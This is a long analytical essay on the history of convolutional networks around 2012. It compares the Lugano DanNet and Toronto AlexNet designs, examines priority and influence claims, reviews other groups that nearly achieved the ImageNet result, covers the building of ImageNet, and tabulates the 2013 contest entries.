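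LeCun's experience supports this case. He recalled in Deep Dojo that before ImageNet, large networks learned their training images perfectly but did badly on new ones. His group added rectification, contrast normalisation and unsupervised pre-training, which brought the networks roughly level with the standard methods. He said that lots of data and very large networks on very fast computers made all of that "moot". He therefore agrees with Schmidhuber that clever additions mattered little, but he credits data as well as speed.

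AlexNet overfitted badly even with 1.2 million images. A network of that size would have had little chance with the 39,000 images in the traffic-sign contest, and a faster card would not have helped. The Lugano group didn't need a large dataset because a network with 1.5 million weights could tell 43 kinds of sign apart.

This argument supports the date of the breakthrough better than it supports crediting the AlexNet team. If the dataset was what had been missing, much of the credit for 2012 belongs to Li and her students, who had no particular interest in neural networks. ImageNet had also been available since 2009, and someone still had to build and train the network, so data alone can't explain why the result came in 2012 and not a year or two earlier.

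### Proving a method and persuading a field

A defender of the Lugano claim can accept nearly all of this history but object that it measures only whether the field was persuaded. Persuasion depends on which datasets are in fashion, who happens to be present and what reviewers will accept, none of which changes whether a method works. On this view, the story of LeCun's rejected paper supports the Lugano claim. If reviewers rejected papers because they used neural networks, then the field's indifference to the 2011 wins reflects reviewers' attitudes more than DanNet's quality.

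The objection applies to many of the usual tributes. In their *Nature* review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the 2012 paper "precipitated the rapid adoption of deep learning" in computer vision. Malik called it the paper that led his field to embrace deep learning, and Hsu complains that DanNet failed to persuade anyone. Schmidhuber could agree with all three and still claim priority for his group.

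According to Hsu, the veteran researchers in Florence were not convinced, and by Malik's account it took another year or two of work by other groups to settle the matter. Anyone who dates the breakthrough by when the field changed its mind should probably choose 2013 or 2014 rather than 2012, and give Girshick, Zeiler and their colleagues part of the credit.

But the objection does not affect the result itself. Even if everyone in Florence had been unimpressed, a single network would still have had a top-5 error of 18.2% on a test where the best hand-designed system had 26.2%. If the San Jose final had convinced every vision researcher in August 2011, their expectation of the same success on ImageNet would have been correct, but still a guess.

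## How alike the two networks were, and whether one led to the other

Schmidhuber calls AlexNet "similar" to DanNet. If the two are very similar, the Lugano group had solved the technical problem by 2011, and the Toronto team mostly tested the solution at a larger scale. Both groups published enough detail to compare the networks. They share the same overall design, but by 2012 the Toronto version was better and much faster to train.

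### Side by side

The network on the left won the traffic-sign final in San Jose. The counts of weights and multiplications follow from the published layer sizes.

| | IDSIA's traffic-sign network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 48×48 pixels, colour | 224×224 pixels, colour |
| Layers with weights | 3 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 5 convolutional, 3 fully connected |
| Weights in convolutional layers | 0.85 million | 2.3 million |
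| Weights in fully connected layers | 0.69 million | 58.6 million |
| Multiplications per forward pass | About 126 million | About 720 million |
| Units | Scaled hyperbolic tangent | ReLU |
| Max-pooling | 2×2 blocks, no overlap | 3×3 blocks, overlapping |
| Defence against overfitting | Random shifts, rotations and resizing | Random crops, mirror images, colour changes, dropout |
| Weight updates | After every image | After every 128 images |
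| Networks averaged | 25 | 5, or 7 with extra data |
| Graphics cards | 4 for the whole committee | 2 for each network |
| Classes | 43 | 1,000 |
| Training images | About 39,000 | About 1.2 million |

Cireşan and colleagues reported 26,640 traffic-sign training images, the size of the training set in January 2011, before Stallkamp and colleagues added the first test set to it.

Both groups stacked the same kinds of layer, started from small random weights and trained by backpropagation on labelled images alone. AlexNet had about forty times as many weights as Lugano's network. Nearly all the extra weights were in the fully connected layers, which combine features and had 85 times as many weights as Lugano's. The convolutional layers, which detect features, had fewer than three times as many.

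The Lugano group also worked at a larger scale than its traffic-sign network suggests. In February 2012, seven months before the ImageNet deadline, Cireşan and colleagues reported training a network on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes. This was nearly as many training images as ImageNet supplied, and almost four times as many classes. The network had four convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights, calculated from its layer sizes. The task was much easier than recognising objects in photographs, but it shows that Toronto was not the only group to train a convolutional network on around a million labelled images.

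The Toronto program was far quicker, though. One epoch took 3.4 hours for the Chinese network and about an hour and a half on two cards for AlexNet, which used more images and about ten times as many multiplications per image. If the Lugano group used a single card, the Toronto program did roughly ten times as much arithmetic per card per hour. Training in batches of 128 images probably explains part of the difference.

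### Which differences mattered

The Toronto team tested several of AlexNet's parts by training networks without them. The figures below, from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, are the percentage points by which each part reduced the error. Top-1 error is how often the program's first guess is wrong.

| Part of AlexNet | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider convolutional layers, on two cards instead of one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
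| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Random colour changes in training | Over 1 | Not reported |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 | Not reported |

The measured gain from width is probably too low, because the one-card network kept the full number of filters in its last convolutional layer and so was more than half the size of the two-card network.

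No single part in this table explains the result. AlexNet's top-5 error on the 2010 test was 17.0%, and the four top-5 gains add up to 4 points. If the gains simply add, its error without them would have been about 21%, still below the best earlier system's 25.7%. The table omits ReLU and dropout, the two parts that Schmidhuber singles out, because the Toronto team did not measure them in the same way.

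Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained a small four-layer network on CIFAR-10, once with ReLU and once with the older units, choosing the best learning rate for each. The ReLU version reached 25% error on the training images six times faster. They added that the size of the effect varies between networks, and that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

At a sixth of the speed, AlexNet would have taken about a month to train instead of five or six days. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. At the slower speed, he could have trained it about a dozen times in that year on his one computer. This partly supports Schmidhuber's view that speed was what mattered. But it suggests that the Lugano network, with its hyperbolic tangents and slower program, was not yet fast enough for ImageNet.

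Dropout is the more serious difference. It approximates the average prediction of an enormous number of smaller networks that share their weights, and takes less computation than training each one separately. Suppose a unit receives 4 from one unit below it and 2 from another, and dropout switches each off half the time during training. The four possible combinations give totals of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which average 3. Keeping both units on and halving their outputs also gives 3, so the program does this for every unit after training. IDSIA had instead averaged 25 networks that it trained separately.

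*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012) reports how dropout affected an early version of AlexNet. On the 2010 ImageNet data, the network's top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best published system using hand-designed features had an error of 45.7%, so the single Toronto network beat it only with dropout.

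According to the appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, so the 6.2 points measure the combined effect of dropout and the layers it protected from overfitting. On CIFAR-10, where the same group applied dropout only to the last hidden layer, it lowered the error by just one point, from 16.6% to 15.6%.

By a rough estimate, a committee of networks without dropout might have won the ImageNet contest, though by a much smaller margin than AlexNet's. Averaging five networks cut AlexNet's top-5 error by a tenth. A similar cut to the 48.6% would give about 44%, slightly better than the hand-designed system. Cireşan and colleagues reported larger gains from their committees, 30 to 40%, but on easier images. Schmidhuber may therefore be right that dropout was not needed to win, but sceptics could have dismissed a narrow win much more easily.

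Anyone could test this now by enlarging the Lugano design, keeping its hyperbolic tangents, training it on the 2012 contest data without dropout, and averaging the predictions of several copies. The test would take little computing by today's standards, and the result would be better evidence of how alike the two networks were than any comparison of diagrams.

Later designers discarded much of what set AlexNet apart. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford found in 2014 that response normalisation did not help on ImageNet, and they went back to pooling in 2×2 blocks without overlap, as DanNet had done. Once cards had more memory, designers no longer needed to split one network's filters between two of them. Microsoft's very deep network of 2015 used neither dropout nor the large hidden layers that had made it necessary. The Oxford and Microsoft networks both kept ReLU, and like DanNet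 and AlexNet, they had many convolutional layers trained on GPUs by backpropagation.

### The one dataset both groups used

Both groups trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and reported errors on the same test images, so these results can be compared more directly.

| Date | Group | Networks averaged | Changes to the training images | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
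| August 2010 | Toronto, with pre-training | 1 | None | 21.1% |
| January 2011 | Lugano | 1 | None | 28.87% |
| January 2011 | Lugano | 1 | Shifted | 19.51% |
| February 2012 | Lugano | 1 | Shifted, rotated and resized | 15.91% |
| February 2012 | Lugano | 8 | The same, with adjusted contrast for four networks | 11.21% |
| July 2012 | Toronto, with dropout | 1 | None | 15.6% |
| Undated | Toronto | 1 | Shifted and mirrored | 13% |
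| Undated | Toronto, with response normalisation | 1 | Shifted and mirrored | 11% |

The 13% and 11% come from *cuda-convnet*, the web page for the program that Krizhevsky later extended to train AlexNet. Toronto's best error rate, 11% with one network, was close to Lugano's 11.21% with eight. Lugano's single-network error rate was 15.91%, so Toronto's network made nearly a third fewer errors, though its score benefited from averaging its predictions over several shifted copies of each test image.

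The gap is widest when neither group altered the training images. Lugano's error was 28.87% in January 2011, and Toronto's was 16.6% by July 2012, even without dropout. Lugano might have improved in the eighteen months between the two results. The February 2012 report again gives an error of about 28% for unaltered images, but that may just repeat the earlier result.

The two networks differed even more in speed. Krizhevsky's took 25 minutes to reach 13% error. The Lugano group's best network of January 2011 took almost nine minutes for each pass through the training images, so after 25 minutes it would still have been on its third.

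The order of events after January 2011 is less certain, because the two best Toronto scores have no dates. The 11% score depends on a kind of response normalisation that Krizhevsky added to the public program on 13 March 2012, so it probably came after Lugano's 11.21%, unless he had tried the idea privately first. The 13% score did not need response normalisation and could date from 2011. If it does, Toronto had the better single network for much of the year in which Lugano was winning contests. If it dates from spring 2012, Lugano led until then.

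### What the Toronto team cited

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton knew the Lugano group's work and cited its reports of January 2011 and February 2012. They credited the group with near-human accuracy on MNIST and named it among those who had earlier used altered training images and non-overlapping pooling. They did not cite it when introducing convolutional networks or their own GPU program.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton directly compared the two networks only once. They called AlexNet's architecture "somewhat similar" to the "columnar" network of Cireşan and colleagues, referring to how they had divided AlexNet between two graphics cards, but noted that their columns, unlike Cireşan's, were not independent. AlexNet's halves also came to specialise without being given different versions of the images. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to colour,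 while those on the other largely ignored it.

The sentence is therefore not an admission that AlexNet as a whole resembled DanNet. Its footnote also cites the January 2011 report, in which Cireşan and colleagues described only single networks; they described columns in the February 2012 report. The wrong citation suggests that the Toronto team added the comparison while writing the paper and had not worked from the Lugano design, but it is weak evidence.

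Citations from 2012 also can't show when the Toronto team first read the Lugano reports. Krizhevsky probably saw the first one early, because he had created CIFAR-10 and was trying for the best score on it himself when the Lugano team announced a new record in January 2011.

### Krizhevsky's own line of work

Krizhevsky was training convolutional networks on graphics cards before the Lugano group published its first one. His home page lists a simple network for CIFAR-10 with one convolutional layer, written for versions of CUDA that date it to about 2009. It ran roughly 140 times faster on a GTX 280 than on an ordinary processor, though he suspected that a well-tuned Intel library would have narrowed the gap. The page also has a set of convolution routines, last updated on 28 May 2010, that could calculate the corrections to a convolutional network's weights. He described some of the routines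 as useful for building networks with several convolutional layers.

That August, *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10* (Krizhevsky, 2010) described a larger network. It was trained on one card, first for 45 hours without labels on 1.6 million small images from the internet, then for another 36 hours with labels. It classified 78.9% of the test images correctly, when the best published result was 74.5%. The manuscript cites no work from Lugano.

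Its design shows where many of AlexNet's features came from.

| | Krizhevsky, August 2010 | Lugano, January 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | ReLU, with an upper limit | Hyperbolic tangent | ReLU |
| Max-pooling | Overlapping | Not overlapping | Overlapping |
| Images per weight update | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Convolutional layers | 1 | 3, for CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Unsupervised pre-training | Yes | No | No |

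AlexNet does not look like a program that started from Lugano's. In the first three rows, it matches Krizhevsky's earlier work and differs from Lugano's. The ReLUs came from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton, also in Toronto. Even splitting the network between two cards had a precedent in Krizhevsky's thesis, where he examined how to train one network on several processors and how much overhead the communication between them added.

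The last two rows are the best evidence for influence. Between August 2010 and AlexNet, Krizhevsky moved to several convolutional layers and gave up pre-training. The Lugano group published a demonstration of both in January 2011, five months before he created the public project for his new program on 29 June. Someone who believes that AlexNet built on DanNet can reasonably cite this timing.

But Krizhevsky had his own reasons for adding layers and dropping pre-training. His 2010 experiments had already shown that depth helped. Accuracy rose from 75.1% with one layer and pooling to 78.9% with a second, fully connected layer. He also meant his May 2010 routines to support several convolutional layers. Pre-training was less necessary on ImageNet because it had enough labels. The Toronto team wrote in 2012 that they had left pre-training out to keep the experiments simple and still expected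 it to help. They probably would not have written this if the Lugano group's work had persuaded them that pre-training was unnecessary.

The Toronto work also had some influence on the Lugano group. Cireşan and colleagues cited Krizhevsky's thesis and tested their program on the dataset from it, but they called the program an "independent implementation". Judging by the published record, Krizhevsky's code was independent too. Both groups drew on LeCun's networks and used the same generation of Nvidia cards, which explains most of the likeness between their networks. The Lugano results may still have influenced the Toronto team in ways that the network's design would not show, by giving them confidence or a score to beat.

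### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the history of Krizhevsky's code between August 2010 and June 2011. If he trained several convolutional layers from random weights before 1 February 2011, when Cireşan and colleagues posted their Lugano report, the report cannot have prompted the change. If he first did so in the weeks after that date, the case for influence would be much stronger, especially if his notes or emails from those weeks mention the report. The code that the Computer History Museum released in 2025 is a single version from 2012, so it doesn't show when he made the change.

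Krizhevsky and Sutskever could also say when they first read the Lugano report and why they dropped pre-training. In his history of AlexNet, Hsu does not discuss whether DanNet influenced them. He writes that Krizhevsky already had his program when Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet in 2011, but this does not establish whether the program predated the Lugano report.

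## The case that some group would have succeeded by 2013

The case for inevitability is that if Ilya Sutskever had never persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet, some other group would have won the contest with a convolutional network in 2013 or soon after, because everything it needed was already public. Fei-Fei Li has described AlexNet as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing "converged for the first time", according to Understanding AI. None of the three was exclusive to Toronto. Hinton gives his own team no special role in a short history that Deep Dojo quotes. In his account, neural networks took off again with better hardware, more data and "a slight improvement in the techniques".

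Several other groups were close to combining the public ingredients by September 2012, when entries for the ImageNet contest were due, but each fell short in its method, its hardware or its interest in the contest. The case depends on these groups, because the ingredients being public doesn't prove that anyone else was about to combine them.

### New York University

LeCun's group had more experience with convolutional networks than anyone, and in January 2011 it came within about one image of matching Lugano on traffic signs. It had struggled far more with photographs of everyday objects. In slides titled *Deep Learning*, from May 2008, LeCun reported that convolutional networks trained on labels were faster and more accurate than shallower methods when they had plenty of labelled examples. LeCun (2009), in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, reported that the same networks did poorly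 when labels were scarce. His example was Caltech-101, where he headed his networks' scores "OUCH!". Li had made this collection of about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories as a doctoral student, and researchers trained on only 30 pictures per category.

The group then studied which parts of a network mattered on such small collections, in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009). A network with two stages of filtering and pooling classified almost 63% of the Caltech-101 images correctly with its filters left at random values. Pre-training followed by training on labels raised this to just over 65%, so learning the filters added only two or three points.

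By November 2011 the group had almost decided to give up pre-training. It wrote up the evidence that month in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), which it never formally published and only posted online five years later. The paper was written before AlexNet, so AlexNet can't have influenced it. The table gives the share of test images that the networks classified correctly.

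| How the network learned | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| From labels alone | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| From labels alone, with a sparsity penalty | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| With the best form of pre-training | 70.6% | 77.6% |

The sparsity penalty adds the size of the units' responses to the error, so training pushes most of the responses towards zero. Jarrett and colleagues concluded that training on labels alone was almost as good as pre-training and much simpler. "Almost as good" is fair for Caltech-101, where the gap was 1.6 points, but generous for CIFAR-10, where it was 4.5. Even so, the New York group was moving towards training on labels alone, as AlexNet did, ten months before the ImageNet deadline and for its own reasons.

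The group was working on a much smaller scale, though. Going by its layer sizes, the CIFAR-10 network had about 400,000 filter weights, compared with 2.3 million in AlexNet's convolutional layers. Jarrett and colleagues called their 77.6% the best result in the peer-reviewed literature. They did not cite Lugano, which had reported 80.5% in January. This is odd because the two groups had competed in San Jose only three months earlier.

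In February 2012 the group's *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012) described a program that labelled every pixel in a photograph of a whole scene with the kind of thing it belonged to, such as road, sky or building. The program ran a convolutional network over the scene at several sizes, so a pixel's label could depend on both fine detail and distant surroundings. The network learned from raw pixels, and the program set records on three collections, one of them with 170 classes. It took less than a second to label a small photograph. Labelling scenes was much closer to what vision researchers cared about than classifying digits or cropped signs, although the collections were tiny compared with ImageNet.

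In an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton said it was "not quite fair" to call his students first, because LeCun had already basically shown that the networks worked on real images. Hinton added that LeCun had realised his New York group could win the ImageNet contest and had tried to get his students and postdocs to enter, but "they all declined".

That story is the best single piece of evidence that the breakthrough was inevitable. It is second-hand and Hinton told it years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, since it makes his own team's win look less remarkable. He also told Mitchell that he himself hadn't really wanted to work on ImageNet.

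The refusals in New York make more sense given the group's research. LeCun (2010) treated convolutional networks' need for many labels as a problem and offered ways to train the networks with very few. A doctoral student who had spent years on learning without labels might not have wanted to find out that ImageNet's million labels made much of that work unnecessary.

The New York group therefore had most of the method and a professor who wanted to enter, but it lacked a volunteer and probably a fast enough program. Hinton believes Krizhevsky's GPU code was much better than anybody else's at the time.

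Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, the other well-known centre of neural network research, was a less likely winner. LeCun said the group had worked on text and "not so much on images", according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*.

### Google and Stanford

Google had far more computing power than any university. Its researchers, working with Andrew Ng of Stanford, trained a network with about a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011). The network learned from 10 million unlabeled frames of YouTube videos, and became famous because one of its units learned to respond to cats.

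The network's result on ImageNet deserved more attention than its cat detector. The team added a classifier, trained the network further on labelled photographs from the full collection, and got 15.8% of test images right across 22,000 categories. This was a 70% relative improvement on the best earlier system, implying that system scored about 9.3%. The test was much harder than the ImageNet contest because it had 22 times as many classes and allowed only one guess per image. So a neural network held the record on the full ImageNet collection before AlexNet won the contest.

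Le and colleagues also suspected that other researchers had failed to learn high-level features partly because training was so slow that they had to shrink their networks and datasets to finish in a practical amount of time.

Their method still differed greatly from AlexNet's. The network was not convolutional, because units at different positions had separate weights, as in the Bonn network of 2009. The project also aimed mainly to learn from unlabelled images, whereas AlexNet learned only from labelled ones. A convolutional network would have had fewer weights to learn, and by training one on a million labelled images, Google could probably have got a better result with far fewer machines.

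The software was ready for such a change. Jeff Dean and his colleagues at Google described it in December 2012, at the conference where Krizhevsky presented the AlexNet paper. Their system, DistBelief, split one network among many machines. It also trained several copies of the network on different parts of the data, and each copy sent its corrections to a shared store of weights. The design did not rule out convolutional networks or require unlabelled data.

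Google's hardware was closer to what was needed than New York's, but its method was further away. Google had chosen to test on ImageNet on its own initiative, which shows some interest in the problem, but it did not enter the 2012 contest. It was also in close touch with Toronto. Hinton told Mitchell that he spent the summer of 2012 working with Dean, so if Google had turned to convolutional networks that autumn, it would be hard to call the discovery independent.

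### Bonn, Lugano and Amsterdam

Sven Behnke's group in Bonn came closest to combining the technical parts early. Its 2009 network had learned from 40,000 photographs. In 2010, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke wrote a GPU program for true convolutional networks and reported that it made training about a hundred times faster. They said this would let such networks learn from large natural photographs.

The Bonn group already had a GPU program, convolution, max-pooling and the right goal. ImageNet offered thirty times as many photographs as the group had used in 2009, and they were free to download. Nobody in the group tried it, perhaps because Behnke worked largely on robots. There is no sign that the group intended to enter the ImageNet competition, so it was further from winning than its technology suggests.

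The Lugano group similarly showed no interest in the ImageNet contest, even after training a network on almost a million Chinese characters. Neither Lugano nor Bonn is listed among the 2013 entrants, although AlexNet had by then shown that a convolutional network could win. Their absence weakens the case that either group was about to win without AlexNet's example, though a win in 2013 would also have brought less prestige.

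The University of Amsterdam won the ImageNet contest's object-locating task in 2011 with hand-designed features and a support vector machine. Russakovsky and colleagues mention that it trained this classifier on a GPU. Amsterdam therefore had the images, the hardware and the motivation a year before AlexNet, but it wasn't using a convolutional network.

| Group | Method by mid-2012 | Hardware | Interest in ImageNet |
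|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Convolutional networks, mostly small | No GPU program to match Toronto's | LeCun wanted to enter |
| Google and Stanford | Huge networks without shared weights | 1,000 machines | Record on the full collection |
| Bonn | Convolutional networks for large photographs | GPUs | No sign of any |
| Lugano | Committees of convolutional networks | GPUs | No sign of any |
| Amsterdam | Hand-designed features | GPUs | Won a task in 2011 |

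No group in the table had everything it needed, but the gaps were mostly small. A student in New York could have changed his mind, and someone in Bonn could have downloaded a dataset. Five groups each needed one or two changes, so the chance that at least one would have made them within two years seems high, even if no particular group was likely to.

That reply wrongly treats the five groups as independent chances of success. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato worked on the New York study of 2009, wrote a paper with Hinton in 2010 and then helped to build Google's network. LeCun had been a postdoc with Hinton. People who move between groups spread doubts as well as good ideas, and in 2010 most of these groups believed that progress would come from learning from unlabelled images.

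### Speech recognition

Deep networks had already beaten the established method in speech recognition. In 2009, Hinton's group showed that the networks could do the acoustic part, matching sounds to units of speech, slightly better than the best existing technology. Hinton told Mitchell that the big speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google then switched to neural networks, and that by 2010 these were clearly the right approach. In 2011, Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. That reduction of about a third is close to AlexNet's margin a year later, when its error rate was 37% lower than its nearest rival's.

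Hinton thinks deep learning succeeded in speech recognition first because the field had large labelled datasets, which American military research funding had paid for. If so, speech researchers went through the same sequence as ImageNet two or three years earlier. They got a large labelled dataset, someone trained a deep network on it, and the specialists gave up their older models.

This makes it very likely that deep learning would have spread through industry without AlexNet. Google was already using deep learning in Android phones in 2012. In a 2009 talk on speech, Hinton had also told about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, so the advice about hardware was already public.

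The success in speech recognition is weaker evidence about vision. The speech groups were not trying to recognise photographs, and vision researchers who had dismissed results on handwritten digits could dismiss results on telephone calls as easily. The speech work also wasn't independent of Toronto, because Hinton's group started it. If Krizhevsky alone had chosen another career, that work would have gone ahead and might have encouraged someone else to try ImageNet. Without Hinton's laboratory, the speech results would probably have come later too.

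### The ImageNet contest of 2013

The organisers announced the 2013 results on 14 November, thirteen months after the workshop in Florence, according to ImageNet. This time 16 of the 18 teams in the classification task, and about 50 of the 59 entries, used convolutional networks, by a count of the descriptions in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Clarifai, with outside data | 11.2% |
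| Clarifai | 11.7% |
| National University of Singapore, networks plus hand-designed features | 13.0% |
| Zeiler and Fergus, New York | 13.5% |
| Andrew Howard | 13.6% |
| Sermanet and colleagues, New York | 14.2% |
| AlexNet in 2012, without extra data | 16.4% |
| Berkeley's copy of AlexNet, one network | 19.2% |
| Singapore, hand-designed features alone | 22.4% |
| University of Tokyo, Fisher vectors | 24.4% |

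In 2013, nine teams had lower error rates than AlexNet's 16.4%. Howard, who ran a consulting business, is the only person listed for his entry, and he beat AlexNet by almost three points. Hand-designed methods also improved, but slowly. The Tokyo team, the runner-up in 2012, kept using Fisher vectors and reduced its error rate from 26.2% to 24.4%.

Clarifai was the company of Matthew Zeiler, who also entered with Rob Fergus of New York University. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the two had complained that nobody clearly understood why networks like AlexNet worked so well or how to improve them. They developed a way to show which patterns in an image activated a given unit deep inside the network, then used these pictures to find weaknesses in AlexNet's design and choose better layers. Clarifai's best single network had 65 million parameters, about as many as AlexNet,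 and trained for ten days on one graphics card. On its own, it had an error of 12.5%.

Pierre Sermanet, whose traffic-sign network had come second to Lugano's, entered the task of locating objects. *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) ran one network over a photograph at many positions and several sizes. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a convolutional network can save computation by reusing most of its sums. At each position the network also predicted the edges of a box around the object, and the program combined boxes that agreed instead of discarding all but one. The team won with an error of 29.9%, compared with AlexNet's 33.5% the year before. Oxford, the only other team in that task, had 46.4%.

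Hand-designed features still led in one task, a new one in which programs had to find every object in a photograph. The Amsterdam team won with a system based on SIFT features, although it also used a convolutional network to estimate which objects were likely to be present. Sermanet and colleagues got a better result after the contest.

Oxford's results show how quickly an expert group could adopt convolutional networks. In 2013 it entered a more elaborate version of its Fisher vectors, which had an error of 23.1%, and its first convolutional network, which had an error of 17.7%. Combining the two reduced the error to 15.2%. Hinton counted Andrew Zisserman, who led the group, among his most vigorous opponents, and recalled with some irritation that within about a year Zisserman's team was making better networks than Toronto.

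### Copying and independent discovery

These scores don't prove that the breakthrough was inevitable, even though so many teams managed it within a year or so, because all of them could already have seen the Toronto design. Krizhevsky's paper described it in detail, and he shared the source code, as Packt notes. Ten of the sixteen teams named the Toronto network, its makers or its code in their descriptions. The Singapore team thanked Krizhevsky for the code, and the Berkeley team set out to reproduce his network and attributed its one extra point of error to leaving out the random colour changes. Five of the other six described using dropout or the same arrangement of five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Only the New York team behind OverFeat described an entry with no obvious borrowing, and LeCun, one of its members, had been at the presentation in Florence.

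Sixteen teams that follow one recipe count as one discovery, so work on a second discovery must have begun before October 2012, or at least without knowledge of the Toronto result. This excludes everything in the 2013 contest except small pieces such as Zeiler's visualisation method, which he had based on networks he published in 2011. New York's supervised networks, Google's record and Bonn's GPU program still count, but they are all near misses. Nobody has identified a second convolutional network from before October 2012 that would have won the contest.

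Even the earlier date does not guarantee that a group worked independently of Krizhevsky, because he had made his program public in June 2011. A group that downloaded it in early 2012 and won the next contest would have relied on him for the hardest part of the work.

The copies are still useful evidence of how hard the task was. Many teams needed only one graphics card and a week or two of training, so a lack of money or equipment can't have stopped most laboratories in 2012. Before AlexNet, they lacked a reason to believe the effort would succeed, as well as the many small decisions that Krizhevsky had spent a year making.

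Those decisions mattered more than the top of the table suggests. Three teams with convolutional networks, two linked to the telecoms company Orange and one from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, had errors of 25% to 26%. Although they had Toronto's example to follow, they lost to Singapore's entry, which used hand-designed features. A team from Saint Petersburg replaced the last layer of its network and got an error of 99.5%, the same as random guessing.

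If nobody had published AlexNet, a first attempt in 2013 could easily have ended up in the same range. It would also have faced stronger competition, since the error of the best hand-designed system had fallen from 26.2% to 22.4%. A convolutional network with an error of 24% would have been a respectable entry, but it would not have changed sceptics' minds.

This worry applies least to New York. Teams that included Zeiler or LeCun took three of the top five places in 2013, and a single OverFeat network had an error of 15.7%. They had learned from AlexNet, but people who could improve on it so soon could probably have built something nearly as good without it, given more time. LeCun had already asked his group to try, but no one had agreed, so the case for a win by 2013 depends largely on whether one of them would have agreed the next time he asked.

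## How much the date depended on particular people and one dataset

The argument that the breakthrough could have come at a different time rests on the choices of a few people. Fei-Fei Li spent years building ImageNet against the advice of people she trusted. Without it, LeCun could not have asked his students to enter the ImageNet contest. Ilya Sutskever talked Alex Krizhevsky, who already had a fast program, into trying the dataset. The Lugano group had a similar network but didn't enter, and nobody entered a deep network in the contest's first two years. If the breakthrough needed all of these choices to go the way they did, a small change could have moved it by years.

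### How Li's group built ImageNet

Li became a professor at Princeton in January 2007. She had checked the 9,000 pictures in Caltech-101 herself over a few months, and noticed that recognition programs did better when they trained on more varied pictures. She wanted a collection covering every kind of object people commonly see. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated there were roughly 30,000. A colleague told her about WordNet, a database that organises 140,000 words by meaning. She left out verbs, adjectives and nouns for things nobody can photograph, such as "truth", and kept about 22,000 kinds of object.

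A few months into the ImageNet project, a mentor told Fei-Fei Li that she had "taken this idea way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. Understanding AI takes this story from Li's memoir. Other researchers doubted that the programs of the day would benefit from so many pictures, and they were largely right about the hand-designed methods of 2010 and 2011.

The project nearly failed at the labelling stage. Li's group searched the web for candidate pictures of each object, and a person then had to confirm that each picture showed it. Li planned to hire dozens of undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for small payments, and it cut the time to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million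 pictures. Li recalls that her lab spent those two years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

Another group had come close to the same idea. In 2008, Torralba and colleagues published TinyImages, a collection of 80 million pictures they had found by searching the web for the words in WordNet. The pictures were only 32 pixels square, and many of the labels were wrong because nobody had checked them, as Russakovsky and colleagues point out. Mechanical Turk was open to everyone, and that same year Sorokin and Forsyth wrote about using it to label images. So other people had both the word list and the cheap labour, but they had not paid for two years of checking that most of their colleagues thought pointless.

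### A contest that was running out of entrants

ImageNet made little impression at first. In 2009, a conference accepted Li's paper as a poster instead of a talk. To attract users, she turned part of the collection into a competition. *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)* (Li, 2010) invited researchers on 12 April to "take advantage of our labeling effort". According to ImageNet, the competition drew more than 150 registrations, but only 11 teams submitted results.

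The number of teams in the ImageNet contest fell to four in 2011, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right. She held the third contest, in 2012, reluctantly, and another organiser might not have held it at all. Six teams entered that year, and 24 entered in 2013.

Cancelling the contest would probably have delayed the field's acceptance of the result more than the result itself. The photographs would still have been free to download, and the answers to the 2010 test were public. The Toronto team also tested a version of AlexNet on the autumn 2009 version of ImageNet, which had 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network's first guess was wrong for 67.4% of the test images, compared with 78.1% for the best published system. That result would have been striking without any contest, but it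 would not have been presented to a packed room in Florence.

The entry lists confirm that almost no teams used neural networks. In the 2010 ImageNet results, many teams describe using SIFT, colour histograms and similar hand-designed features. A team from the University of California, Irvine, trained its classifier on only the first 400 images in each class, leaving much of the data unused. One team, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, described using a neural network to shrink its hand-designed features before passing them to a simple statistical classifier. It came last, with an error of 98.8%, barely better than guessing. The organisers' later paper gives the error as 78.7%, which would still be last.

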